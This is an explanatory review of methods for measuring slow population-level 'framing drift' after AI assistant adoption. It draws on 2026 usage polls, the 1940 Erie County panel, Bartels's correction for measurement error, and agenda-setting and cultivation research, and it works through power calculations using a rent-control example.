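# Measuring slow changes in how populations frame issues after they adopt AI assistants

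## What framing drift is and why it is hard to measure

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or writing tool, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A frame is the way someone presents or understands an issue, including what it is about, which considerations count and which options exist. Framing drift is a gradual change, over months or years, in the frames a population uses. People who consult an assistant every day may slowly come to describe disputes in the assistant's terms, even if no single conversation changes their minds.

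Assistants have spread quickly enough to make this a practical question. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured framing drift across a population directly. Researchers have measured related things, including the words people use and the positions they take, and they can draw on methods from more than eighty years of research on media effects.

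### Frames, and what can drift

Scholars have never settled on one definition of framing (de Vreese and Lecheler, *Framing Theory*). Under a widely used definition from Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

When a city council proposes to cap rents, residents who know the same facts about the city may still frame the issue differently. One sees a question of fairness: long-standing tenants are losing their homes, landlords have too much bargaining power, and a cap would put that right. Another sees a question of supply: the city has too few homes, a cap would discourage owners from letting them, and the council should build instead. A third sees a question of property rights and thinks the council has no business rewriting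 a private contract.

Residents' understanding of what a housing dispute is about can drift. If they used to talk about evictions and begin to talk about housing shortages, the subject of the dispute has changed for them, whichever side they are on.

The options people think of can drift too. A city worried about rents could cap them, build public housing, pay allowances to poorer tenants, loosen planning rules or do nothing. Residents who mostly read answers that weigh a cap against new building may stop thinking of allowances, even if nobody has argued against them. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Journalists covered the real dispute between those two and, by their usual standards,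 did not consider other views newsworthy.

People's sense of what counts as neutral may also shift. A summary that balances protection for tenants against the supply of homes will seem even-handed to many readers, but a defender of property rights would notice that it leaves out the main objection. Entman observed that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. Assistants raise the same difficulty because their makers disagree about what neutrality requires. In their Carnegie Endowment article *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) note that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI stresses objectivity, and Meta wants its models to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. A user could come to accept any of these as the ordinary meaning of "balanced".

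Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. Framing drift is a change in receivers and the culture. An assistant's answers are texts, and Entman warned that a frame in a text may not influence its audience. Evidence about what assistants tell people is therefore necessary for the argument but cannot establish drift by itself.

### Persuasion, salience and factual learning

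Persuasion changes someone's position, but the way a person frames an issue can change while their position stays the same. For example, a resident might rate their support for a rent cap at 7 out of 10 because they think evictions are unfair, and later give the same rating because they see the cap as a stopgap until the city builds more homes. A poll that measures only support for the cap would not detect this change.

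Salience is how prominent or important an issue seems. Rent can move up a resident's list of worries while the resident goes on seeing it exactly as before. (Entman also uses the word for the prominence of particular considerations within an issue, and in that narrower sense salience is part of framing.)

Factual learning is harder to separate from framing, as German experiments on rent control illustrate. In *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, Müller and Gsottbauer (2021) randomly gave each of 4,034 survey participants one of four short texts. One reported that rent control in San Francisco had cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, another that the policy had probably raised market rents in the long run, and a third that more than 80% of economists on an expert panel opposed rent control. The fourth was about the economics of Brexit. Compared with the Brexit readers, people who saw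 the 15% figure lowered their estimates of the effect on supply by about 3.5 percentage points. Support for rent control fell in all three groups that read about it, most among those who read about the economists. Yet fairness and personal financial interest remained the main drivers of support. Someone can accept the San Francisco figure and still see rent control as a question of fairness.

*Which factors affect public support for economic policies?* (Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger, 2025) came closer to a framing experiment. Among 18,000 Germans, agreement with rent control fell when the researchers highlighted its undesirable effects on prices and supply, and rose when they pointed out that it can prevent the displacement of low-income tenants. But participants might have responded either to the emphasis or to a fact that was new to them, and measuring agreement alone can't distinguish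 the two. Participants in a registered trial, *Economists’ Narratives, Economic Literacy, and Support for Rent Control*, answer more suitable questions. They describe, partly in their own words, how they think stricter rent control works, and the trial treats changes in those descriptions and changes in support as separate outcomes. A study of framing drift would need a similar design.

### Average, spread and convergence

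A population's answers can change a lot while their average stays the same. Suppose residents rate the rent dispute from 0 (entirely about fairness) to 10 (entirely about supply). At first, half answer 2 and half answer 8. Some years later, half answer 4 and half answer 6. The average is 5 both times, but the later answers are closer together. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. In this example it falls from 3 to 1.

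People can also converge without changing the average or the SD. Suppose each resident names two of four considerations: fairness, supply, property rights and neighbourhood stability. At first, all six possible pairs are equally common. Later, half the residents name fairness and supply, and the other half name property rights and stability. Half the population still mentions each consideration, so the average and SD for every item are unchanged. But the number of pairs in use has fallen from six to two, and the chance that two randomly chosen residents give the same answer has risen from one in six to one in two. Because drift can occur while the average stays flat, researchers have to compare whole answers as well as scores.

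### How many people assistants reach

Estimates of reach depend heavily on what pollsters asked. Besides the Pew survey, the relevant American polls of 2026 include the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare*, AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026*, and the polling company Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* and *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*.

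| Pollster | What US adults reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 79% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Read AI summaries above search results | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use a chatbot | 49% |
| Verasight | Use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use a chatbot to search for information | 42% |
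| Gallup | Rely on AI for news, at least "only a little" | 42% |
| Verasight | Get news from chatbots, at least rarely | 39% |
| Verasight | Get news from chatbots, at least sometimes | 19% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Use a chatbot to get news | 13% |
| AP-NORC | Use AI chatbots for news | 11% |
| Gallup | Rely on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 7% |
| Gallup | Name AI among their top three news sources | 2% |

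Much of the range depends on how much use or reliance an analyst counts. The Verasight news figure doubles if "rarely" counts as use, and the Gallup figure rises from 7% to 42% as weaker degrees of reliance are included. The range also depends on which technology the question covers. "Interacting with AI" can include reading a search summary or using a phone feature, while Pew asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Pew then asked the news question only of people who said they use chatbots, which leaves out people who see news in search summaries but don't use chatbots.

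The polls that Metaxa and Engler cite fit the same pattern. In March 2026, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39% had used it to understand politics "at least rarely". In a February poll, 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections, which measures intention. By contrast, the figure of 13% of eligible UK voters measures actual use for election information in the week before the 2024 election.

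Trends also need careful interpretation when question wording changes. The share of chatbot users in Pew's surveys rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the question changed from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. People who tried a chatbot once and gave up should be counted only in the 2024 figure, so the increase may understate the growth in regular use.

Records of behaviour give a different picture. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) found in desktop browsing data that AI tools of this kind took up 2.9% of online time, slightly more than news sites at 2.5%. Most use has little to do with politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million public conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly requests for information, drafting or help with documents. Pew's respondents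 also reported practical uses, with 38% of employed adults using chatbots for tasks at work. If assistants do spread frames, much of the exposure may come through practical tasks, such as writing a tenant's letter to a landlord, that questions about news or politics would miss.

### The quantity to estimate

Researchers want to know how a population frames issues now that it has assistants, minus how the same population would have framed them at the same date had it never adopted assistants:

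effect of assistants = frames with assistants − frames without assistants

Suppose 30% of residents described rent control mainly as a supply question in 2023 and 38% do so in 2027, a drift of eight points. If 36% would have done so in 2027 without AI assistants, perhaps because homebuilding had collapsed, then assistants account for two of the eight points. Nobody can observe that 36%, so every method of measuring the assistants' effect has to estimate it, usually from a comparison group of people or places not exposed to them.

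Random assignment provides the most trustworthy comparison group. A researcher could recruit 1,000 residents and randomly give half of them an assistant for a year while the rest agree to go without. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the assistant users end the year at 5.3 on the fairness–supply scale and the others at 5.0, the estimated effect is 0.3 points. If the SD is 3, this is 0.1 SD, a unit that allows comparison with studies that use other scales. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.1 SD is five percentage points.

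Detecting small effects requires large groups. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level. That takes about 400 people in each group for an effect of 0.2 SD, 1,600 for 0.1 SD, and 6,300 for 0.05 SD. With 500 in each group, the coin-toss study would probably miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

### Why the comparison is difficult

Outside experiments, people choose whether to adopt an assistant, and adopters differ from non-adopters. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults. Among people who do not use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, 54% gave privacy concerns and 45% gave distrust of the information's accuracy. Surveys record age, so analysts can adjust for it. General wariness of technology and institutions is harder to adjust for, and wary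 people could easily view landlords and councils differently.

Other events also move opinion while assistants spread. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg survey, which re-interviewed mostly the same people. Among heavy users of AI it rose by 12 points, and anyone who looked only at them might have credited AI use with the change. It rose by 11 points among people who had not used AI in the past month. (The groups are small, and people could switch between them from one wave to the next, so the one-point gap means little.)

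That comparison requires non-users, who are becoming scarce. Half of American adults do not use chatbots, but 60% read AI search summaries, so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. In the summer Annenberg wave, only 21% reported no contact with AI in the past month. The share was 34% among people 65 and over and 15% among those under 30, so the remaining comparison group is increasingly older.

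It is hard to establish what AI assistants told people and how often people used them. According to Metaxa and Engler, assistants' answers change from week to week and from user to user, often disappear afterwards, and pass through other software before reaching the user. Researchers therefore cannot reconstruct what a person read last year unless someone recorded it at the time. Large collections of conversations do not solve this problem because, as Zu notes, they are not probability samples of users. Self-reports are also unstable, and Annenberg respondents' answers about how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66 over four months. Some of that instability reflects real changes in habits, but if all of it were random error, a true effect of 0.10 SD for each step up in use would be estimated at about 0.07 SD.

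Another difficulty is spillover, an effect on people who did not have the exposure themselves. A resident who has never opened an assistant may read a campaign leaflet that a neighbour drafted with one. Frames could also spread through chains of software. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) includes a study of which competing political frames survive when AI systems pass a text from one to another. Because of spillover, comparing users with non-users understates the total shift. If half the city adopts assistants, and users shift by four points and non-users by three, the comparison shows a one-point effect, although the city as a whole has shifted by three and a half. Randomly assigning individuals does not solve this, since both groups live among the same neighbours and read the same newspapers.

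Finally, people may interpret the rating scale differently as their framing changes. A resident might at first call an article balanced if it quotes both a landlord and a tenant, and later call it balanced if it reads like an assistant's summary. The resident would give the same score both times.

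## Panel surveys from 1940 to the 1990s: following the same people

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times and compare each person's answers over time. Ordinary polls sample different people each time, so they measure only the net change, which can be close to zero even when many people have moved in opposite directions.

### The Erie County study

In May 1940, twelve to fifteen interviewers began calling at every fourth house in Erie County, Ohio, to learn how voters made up their minds in that year's presidential election between the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt and the Republican Wendell Willkie. The researchers, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, reported the results in *The People's Choice* (1944). From a sample of about 3,000 residents, they formed four matched groups of 600. One group, the panel, gave seven interviews between May and November.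 The other groups each gave only one interview after the first, in July, August or October, so that the researchers could check whether repeated questioning had changed the panel.

For 483 people, the researchers could compare the October interview with the vote in November:

| Intention in October | Voted Republican | Voted Democratic | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 215 | 4 | 10 |
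| Democratic | 7 | 144 | 16 |
| Undecided | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Not planning to vote | 6 | 0 | 59 |

In October, 42% of those who named a party intended to vote Democratic, and in November, 41% of those who voted did so. Two separate polls would have shown almost no change, yet 13% of the panel had changed in some way. The same could happen with frames if some residents came to see rent control as a question of supply while just as many stopped seeing it that way.

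### Why scholars concluded that media effects are small

Few people in Erie County switched sides between May and October. Lazarsfeld and colleagues used income level, religion and place of residence to predict which party each person would lean towards. Some 14% were undecided in May and chose the predicted party by October, which the researchers called activation. Only 8% were converted, meaning they ended up against their predicted leaning. The largest group, 53%, named the same party both times, so the campaign could at most have reinforced their choice. Most of the rest stayed or became undecided. The researchers thought even 8% was probably too high, because their crude prediction counted some people with mixed leanings as converts.

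Voters had also limited their own exposure to persuasion. About two-thirds of those who stuck with one party saw and heard more of their own side's propaganda than of the other's. Most people who followed the campaign closely already had firm views, and those who might have changed their minds paid the least attention.

The political scientist Larry Bartels recounts in *Messages Received* (1993) that this study and its successors became the classic evidence that the media have "minimal effects", and that research on the subject dwindled for years. But the Erie County evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the two parties were campaigning against each other. Lazarsfeld and colleagues warned that if one side had controlled the media, only its most committed opponents might have held out. Later researchers also re-analysed the interviews, which are archived as *Erie County Study, 1940*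 (2006). According to an editor's note in the Greek edition, 47% of Republicans exposed to Democratic media voted for Roosevelt, against 15% of undecided Republicans exposed to Republican media. Since people chose what to read and hear, some of that gap may reflect doubts they already had. Lowery and De Fleur note in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that critics also doubt that findings from one Ohio county in 1940 hold everywhere.

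Slow change was larger than campaign change even in Erie County. Of the people who had voted Democratic in 1936, 21% had left the party by May 1940, and another 8% left during the campaign, though at a faster monthly rate. The panel covered only the campaign, so people must have reported their 1936 votes from memory.

The study also came close to observing a change of frame. Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded that when the media did convert people, they did so by redefining what the election was about. One poor Catholic carpenter had voted for Roosevelt twice and still approved of his record, but switched to Willkie because he had come to see a third term as a step towards dictatorship. Such cases were rare. Only six voters who thought well of Roosevelt, about 2% of the Republican vote, gave the third term as their sole reason for switching. However, interviewers asked for detailed reasons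 mainly when someone's voting intention changed, so they would largely have missed voters who came to see the election differently but still backed the same candidate.

People who changed party also tended to move toward the usual vote of their social group. Of 54 people who switched, 36 differed from that vote beforehand and 20 did afterwards. Groups became more uniform internally and more different from one another. If frames drift in the same way, a researcher who measures only the spread of answers across the whole population could miss convergence within neighbourhoods or professions.

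### Hovland's explanation

By the 1950s, psychologists could readily change opinions in experiments, while survey researchers struggled to find people the media had converted. The psychologist Carl Hovland argued in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959) that both sets of findings could be right because the two methods study different situations.

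Experiments and surveys differ most obviously in who is exposed to a message. An experimenter shows it to everyone in the study, including people who disagree with it, whereas people outside the laboratory choose what to hear and tend to choose messages that match what they already believe. Experimenters also usually test one message and measure its effect soon afterwards. Surveys cover whole campaigns, and the interview may come weeks after any particular message, when its effect has faded.

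The setting also matters, because a message that students receive in a classroom may carry some of the teacher's authority, and they often have no chance to discuss it before answering. People who receive a message at home talk it over with family and friends, who mostly share their earlier views and may lead them to return to those views. Experimenters also tend to recruit students, while surveys sample the general population. Experimenters pick issues on which opinions can change, and survey researchers often study deeply held attitudes, such as party loyalty.

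Everyday use of assistants falls between these situations, while laboratory studies of AI persuasion resemble Hovland's experiments. People choose what to ask but usually don't choose the frame of the answer, so selective exposure may protect them less than it protected the voters of Erie County. They may also have no firm view about which considerations belong in a housing dispute. But they still talk to their neighbours afterwards, and a frame that shifts their answers for an hour may have no effect a month later.

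### How bad measures of exposure hide effects

Surveys can also understate effects because people misreport their exposure. Suppose heavy users of assistants average 5.6 on the fairness–supply scale and an equally large group of light users averages 5.0. With an SD of 3, the gap of 0.6 points is 0.2 SD. Now suppose a fifth of each group report being in the other. The self-reported heavy users are then four-fifths heavy and one-fifth light users, and average 5.48. The self-reported light users average 5.12. The measured gap is 0.36 points, or 0.12 SD, and a study needs nearly three times as many people to detect it as to detect the true gap.

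Bartels estimated the size of this problem from a national panel that answered questions in February, June and September 1980. Three waves make it possible to separate random error from real changes in habit. Real changes accumulate, so they weaken the correlation between the first and third waves more than the correlation between neighbouring waves. Random error weakens all three alike. If the errors in different waves are unrelated, then for the middle wave:

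reliability = (correlation of waves 1 and 2 × correlation of waves 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of waves 1 and 3

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If neighbouring waves of a three-wave panel correlate at 0.60 and the first and third correlate at 0.48, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60) ÷ 0.48, or 0.75. Bartels found a reliability of 0.75 for watching television news and 0.78 for reading a newspaper, so about a quarter of the variation was noise.

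Ordinary regressions, which ignore this noise, understated the effects of exposure by as much as half. In the corrected estimates, regular viewing of network news moved opinions by an average of three to six points on a 100-point scale, depending on the kind of opinion. Newspapers had about half as much effect.

Bartels also corrected for noise in people's earlier opinions, and this correction made those opinions look far more stable. More than 80% of the information behind people's September opinions had seemed to reach them since February, but the correction reduced that share to little more than a third. People who give new information so little weight will change only if it differs sharply from what they believe, so media messages had to be about three times as distinctive as ordinary regressions implied to produce the changes he observed.

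The correction makes the estimates larger but no more certain. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, averaged almost four points for television. More than half of the estimates for television and newspapers were smaller than their standard errors. With a standard error of four points, an effect must be about 11 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For ratings of President Carter, that is roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

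John Zaller went further in *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived* (1996), arguing that the media often have large effects that researchers miss, because rival messages push the same people in opposite directions and surveys are bad at establishing who took in which message. Some of Bartels's results fit this account. Television news lowered viewers' opinion of Carter's competence by about five points in the first half of the 1980 campaign and raised it by four in the second, although both estimates are imprecise. If assistants consistently favoured one frame, their effects would not cancel each other out in this way, though other media might still counter them.

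Reporting errors can also be systematic. In one study that Prior (2009) cites, 35% of respondents said they listened to National Public Radio, while audience ratings put the figure at 6%. If the ratings were right, at most about one in six of the people who said they listened actually did. An effect of 0.3 SD on real listeners would then look like about 0.05 SD.

Better questions may measure exposure more accurately. Price and Zaller, in *Evaluation of Media Exposure Items In the 1989 NES Pilot Study* (1990), recommended testing whether people could recall recent news stories, which is closer to measuring what they took in. This would be hard to do for assistants, because their users don't all see the same content. Asking about particular sources may be more promising. Dilliplane (2013) found that people could reliably report which television programmes they watched regularly, and that these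 reports predicted how much they later learned about candidates' positions. A comparable survey would ask which assistant people use and for which tasks.

### What a panel can and cannot separate

Suppose people who adopt an assistant move from 5.8 to 6.1 on the fairness–supply scale over a year, while those who don't move from 4.6 to 4.7. A single survey at the end would show a gap of 1.4 points, but 1.2 points of that gap existed at the start, perhaps because adopters are younger or more interested in economics. A panel analyst subtracts the non-adopters' change of 0.1 from the adopters' change of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 points. This removes the effect of any stable difference between the groups, even one nobody measured, as long as its influence on the answers stays the same.

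Following the same people does not rule out reverse causation. A resident who becomes interested in planning rules may start using an assistant to read about them, so that the new frame leads to the new habit. Frequent interviews help show which came first, but the order of events can mislead. In Erie County, people who were undecided in May tended later to support the candidate they had expected to win. Lazarsfeld and colleagues believed there was a bandwagon effect, but they also suspected that some of these people had nearly made up their minds in May and found it safer to predict a winner than to state a preference.

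Events that coincide with adoption cause similar problems. If a collapse in homebuilding affects everyone equally, it cancels out in the comparison. But a new job may bring both an assistant and colleagues who talk about housing in terms of supply. A rent crisis might also affect young tenants most, and young people are more likely to use assistants.

Comparing changes also makes error a larger share of the variation, because it removes real, stable differences between people and keeps the noise from both interviews. If answers about AI use had a reliability of 0.75, like Bartels's television question, and correlated at 0.66 between waves, as in the Annenberg survey, the reliability of the *change* in reported use would be (0.75 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.26. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent variation in change would be error. According to Long, a communication researcher, a 2019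 meta-analysis by Scharkow found so little real change in people's media use that Scharkow questioned the value of repeated self-reports in long-term research. Panels on assistants have an advantage while many people are still moving from no use to daily use, because people should find such a large change easier to report than a small change in viewing habits.

Even accurate reports would not capture spillover. Most people in Erie County got much of their political information from acquaintances who followed the media more closely.

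### Dropout and repeated questioning

Some members of every panel refuse further interviews, fall ill or move away. Lazarsfeld and colleagues kept incomplete cases to 14% over seven interviews, which later researchers found remarkably low. The 1980 panel kept 758 of its original 1,008 members over eight months, a loss of a quarter. If a study lost 25% of its members each year, it would need to recruit almost 12,000 people to have 5,000 left after three years.

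Dropout also biases the result if those who leave would have changed differently from those who stay. If a quarter of assistant users leave, and they would have shifted by 0.08 SD less than those who stay, the average shift among the remaining users is 0.02 SD too high. This bias hardly matters in a study of large effects, but it could account for all of a small drift.

Being questioned can also change people. The Erie County panel became more interested in the election than the groups interviewed only twice, and its members voted at a somewhat higher rate than the county as a whole, though the interviews did not alter the balance between the parties. In a study of frames, a tenant asked every few months whether rent control is about fairness or supply may begin to think in those terms. This effect cancels out in a comparison of users and non-users if both react alike, but users might ask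 their assistant about the question. Comparing the panel with fresh groups, as in Erie County, would help researchers detect such effects.

Longer panels make both problems worse, but shorter ones may miss the change. Bartels concluded that eight months was too short to capture how opinions had originally formed, and the recent twelve-month panel of chatbot users is not much longer.

### How small a change a panel can detect

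Suppose that answers have an SD of 1 in each of two waves and correlate at *r* between them. One person's change then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2*r*, or 2(1 − *r*). Averaging over *n* people divides the variance by *n*, and subtracting one group's average change from another's doubles it. The standard error of the difference, in SD, is therefore:

standard error = √(4(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have the usual 80% chance of being detected. With a correlation of 0.7 and 5,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.0155, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.043 SD.

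| People in each group | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.23 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 5,000 | 0.056 SD | 0.043 SD | 0.025 SD |
| 23,500 | 0.026 SD | 0.020 SD | 0.012 SD |

The top row corresponds to the Erie County panel split into equal halves. At a correlation of 0.7, it would probably have missed any effect much below 0.18 SD, so its failure to find widespread conversion is only weak evidence against slow, small shifts. Detecting a drift of 0.02 SD, or one percentage point on an evenly split yes-or-no question, requires about 23,500 people in each group.

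When the correlation between people's answers in two waves is 0.5, comparing changes is no more precise than comparing two groups in a single survey, and at lower correlations it is less precise. The correlation for a single question about framing could easily be that low. Combining several questions about the same frame would help. Bartels cut the standard errors of his exposure estimates by almost a third when he grouped related judgements of the candidates.

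Unequal groups reduce precision. If only 21% of a 10,000-person panel had no contact with AI, the smallest detectable difference at a correlation of 0.7 would rise from 0.043 to 0.053 SD. Misreported use has a larger effect. With equal groups and the same correlation, detecting a true difference of 0.05 SD requires about 3,800 people per group if the researchers know who uses assistants, and about 10,500 if a fifth of each group misreport their use.

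## Agenda-setting and cultivation research since 1972

When surveys kept finding that the media changed few people's positions, some scholars looked for a different kind of influence. The political scientist Bernard Cohen had written in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Researchers call this effect on the salience of issues agenda-setting. If newspapers report on rents every day for a month, readers may come to see rents as one of the country's main problems without changing their minds about rent control.

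### The Chapel Hill study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the results in 1972. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked what the government should concentrate on. They then measured how much attention the newspapers, news magazines and television networks available in the town gave to five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The issues that got the most coverage were also the ones that most concerned the voters, with a correlation of 0.97.

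To see how much such a figure can prove, suppose a researcher ranks five issues by news coverage and again by public concern, with no ties. If *d* is the difference between an issue's two ranks, then:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of all five *d*² ÷ 20)

Two identical rankings of five issues have a correlation of 1. If two neighbouring issues trade places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation falls to 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give 0.9 or more, so two unrelated rankings would match this closely about once in 24 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a correlation as high as the one in Chapel Hill.

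The correlation is much weaker evidence that news coverage shaped voters' priorities. In 1968 American soldiers were dying in Vietnam and riots had broken out in many cities, so journalists and voters could have reached the same priorities independently. Editors also try to cover what their readers already care about. Because McCombs and Shaw compared the news as a whole with voters as a group, they could not tell whether people who worried about crime had seen more news about crime.

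Rankings can also stay the same when opinion shifts substantially. Suppose 40% of residents name crime as the main problem in two surveys, the share naming rents rises from 22% to 38%, and no other issue passes 20%. Rents rank second both times. With five issues, the rank correlation can change only in steps of 0.1, which may be one reason later results vary so much. McCombs reports a correlation of 0.39 for the Japanese city of Machida and a rise from 0.43 to 0.80 in Buenos Aires.

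Researchers who followed news and opinion over time found firmer support for agenda-setting. Public concern about problems such as civil rights, Vietnam and inflation rose and fell with the attention the national press gave them, both in the 1960s and over a longer period. But a worsening war produces both more coverage and more concern, so even these studies could not separate the effect of the news from the effect of the events it covered.

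### Altered newscasts

An experiment can make that separation. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. The researchers had secretly edited the recordings, inserting old stories about one national problem and usually cutting another story to make room. Participants rated the importance of eight problems the day before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last.

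In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and defence rose from sixth to second in their ranking. Among 15 people whose newscasts left out defence, its position hardly moved. In the second experiment, three groups each saw 15 to 21 minutes of stories about a different problem. This time the researchers also asked how well Jimmy Carter, who had just left office, had handled each problem and performed overall.

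| Problem in the added stories | Viewers | Rank before and after | Correlation with Carter's overall rating, if the news stressed the problem | The same, if the news neglected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 15 | 6th to 4th | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 14 | 5th to 2nd | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 15 | No significant rise in importance | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Inflation had little room to rise, since participants had started by giving it an average of 18.5 out of 20.

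The correlations are the more interesting result for framing. After a week of stories about defence, people relied more on Carter's defence record when they judged his presidency. Iyengar and colleagues called this priming. It changes which considerations count and can do so without changing anyone's average rating. A study of framing drift could use the same measure. It could ask residents how fair a rent cap is, how it would affect housing supply and whether they support it, then check whether support comes to depend more on supply and less on fairness.

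That check would need about 4,200 assistant users and as many non-users to detect a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 in the correlation between users' views on supply and their support for the cap. The New Haven groups were far too small to detect such a change. With 14 people in each of two groups, an experiment will usually miss any difference in average ratings smaller than about one SD, and studies this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find. By an ordinary test, only the defence gap in the table is clearly larger than chance would produce.

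Even these calculations are generous, because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions rather than individuals to each version of the news. The second experiment had only three sessions per version. People sometimes chatted as they watched, so one talkative viewer could have influenced everyone in the room. Iyengar and Kinder later ran more experiments of this kind and published them in *News That Matters* (1987).

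The New Haven viewers who remembered more of the stories did not shift their agendas more. If that holds generally, the recall tests that Price and Zaller recommended would measure attention well but fail to identify the people whose agendas had shifted. Viewers who silently argued with the stories changed less, and most of them already knew a lot about politics. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject may have few counterarguments ready, though unlike those viewers, that person chose what to learn about.

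### From issues to attributes

Later researchers applied the same idea within a single issue. News about rents can focus on evictions, landlords' costs or the shortage of homes, and readers may come to see whichever attribute the news emphasizes as the most important part of the issue. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, note that this shift from issues to attributes brought the field closer to research on framing. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) described a new consensus that the news influences both what people think about and how they think about it.

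Attribute agendas are attractive to measure because researchers can count how often each attribute is mentioned. For example, they can ask residents what comes to mind about rent control and count the responses that mention supply, then count the news stories or assistants' answers that mention it. Such counts come close to measuring salience in Entman's narrower sense.

But a count leaves out how people connect the considerations. Two residents might both say "not enough homes", one because planning rules prevent building and the other because investors keep flats empty. They name the same attribute but disagree about the cause and the remedy, which are central to Entman's definition of a frame. If the population moved from blaming investors to blaming planning rules, the count would stay the same.

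### Cultivation analysis

Most agenda-setting studies cover weeks or months of news. George Gerbner, a communication researcher, wanted to know how decades of television affect people. He argued that television's many programmes form one system of stories that nearly everyone watches, and that this system gradually shapes, or cultivates, viewers' beliefs about the real world. Of the older theories of media influence, cultivation is perhaps the closest to framing drift.

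Each year from 1967, Gerbner and his colleagues recorded a week of American network drama and counted what it contained. According to museum.tv's *Audience Research*, crime was at least ten times as common in prime time as in real life. The researchers then surveyed the public about the real world, without mentioning television, and compared the answers of light, medium and heavy viewers. Heavy viewers were more likely to overestimate violence and to say they would be afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night.

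The comparison depends on a question about viewing hours, and researchers have grouped the answers inconsistently. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, found that every study had relied on self-reports and that few had questioned the same viewers more than once. Someone who watches two hours a day would be a medium viewer in some of the studies Potter reviewed and a heavy viewer in another, which started its heavy group at ten hours a week. Surveys that sort people into light and heavy users of assistants also have to choose cutoffs, and an analyst who tries several will sometimes find one that produces a gap between the groups.

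A more serious objection is that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in other ways. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) recounts how early critics tested this. Doob and Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes separately reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner had used, and the effects disappeared when they adjusted for several demographic characteristics at once. People with low incomes or little education watched more television and trusted others less. Hirsch also separated non-viewers from light viewers and found that the non-viewers gave more fearful answers on many questions, which is the opposite of what cultivation should produce.

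Gerbner's group replied that an average across the whole population can conceal effects within it. Television might draw different groups towards a shared outlook, which they called mainstreaming, or have more influence on people whose surroundings resemble what they see on screen, which they called resonance. Mainstreaming is a reasonable hypothesis, and a flat average would hide it, but selection can produce the same pattern. If the heaviest viewers in every social group are retired, ill or out of work, they may resemble one another whatever they watch. A theory that allows groups to move together or apart is also hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which groups will do which.

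### Small correlations and universal exposure

*Two Decades of Cultivation Research* (Morgan and Shanahan) found an average correlation of 0.09 between television viewing and beliefs that match television's portrayal of the world. Adding more recent studies barely changes the figure. However, smaller samples tend to show larger correlations, which can happen when journals publish mainly positive results. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.123 for social media use across 66 independent samples.

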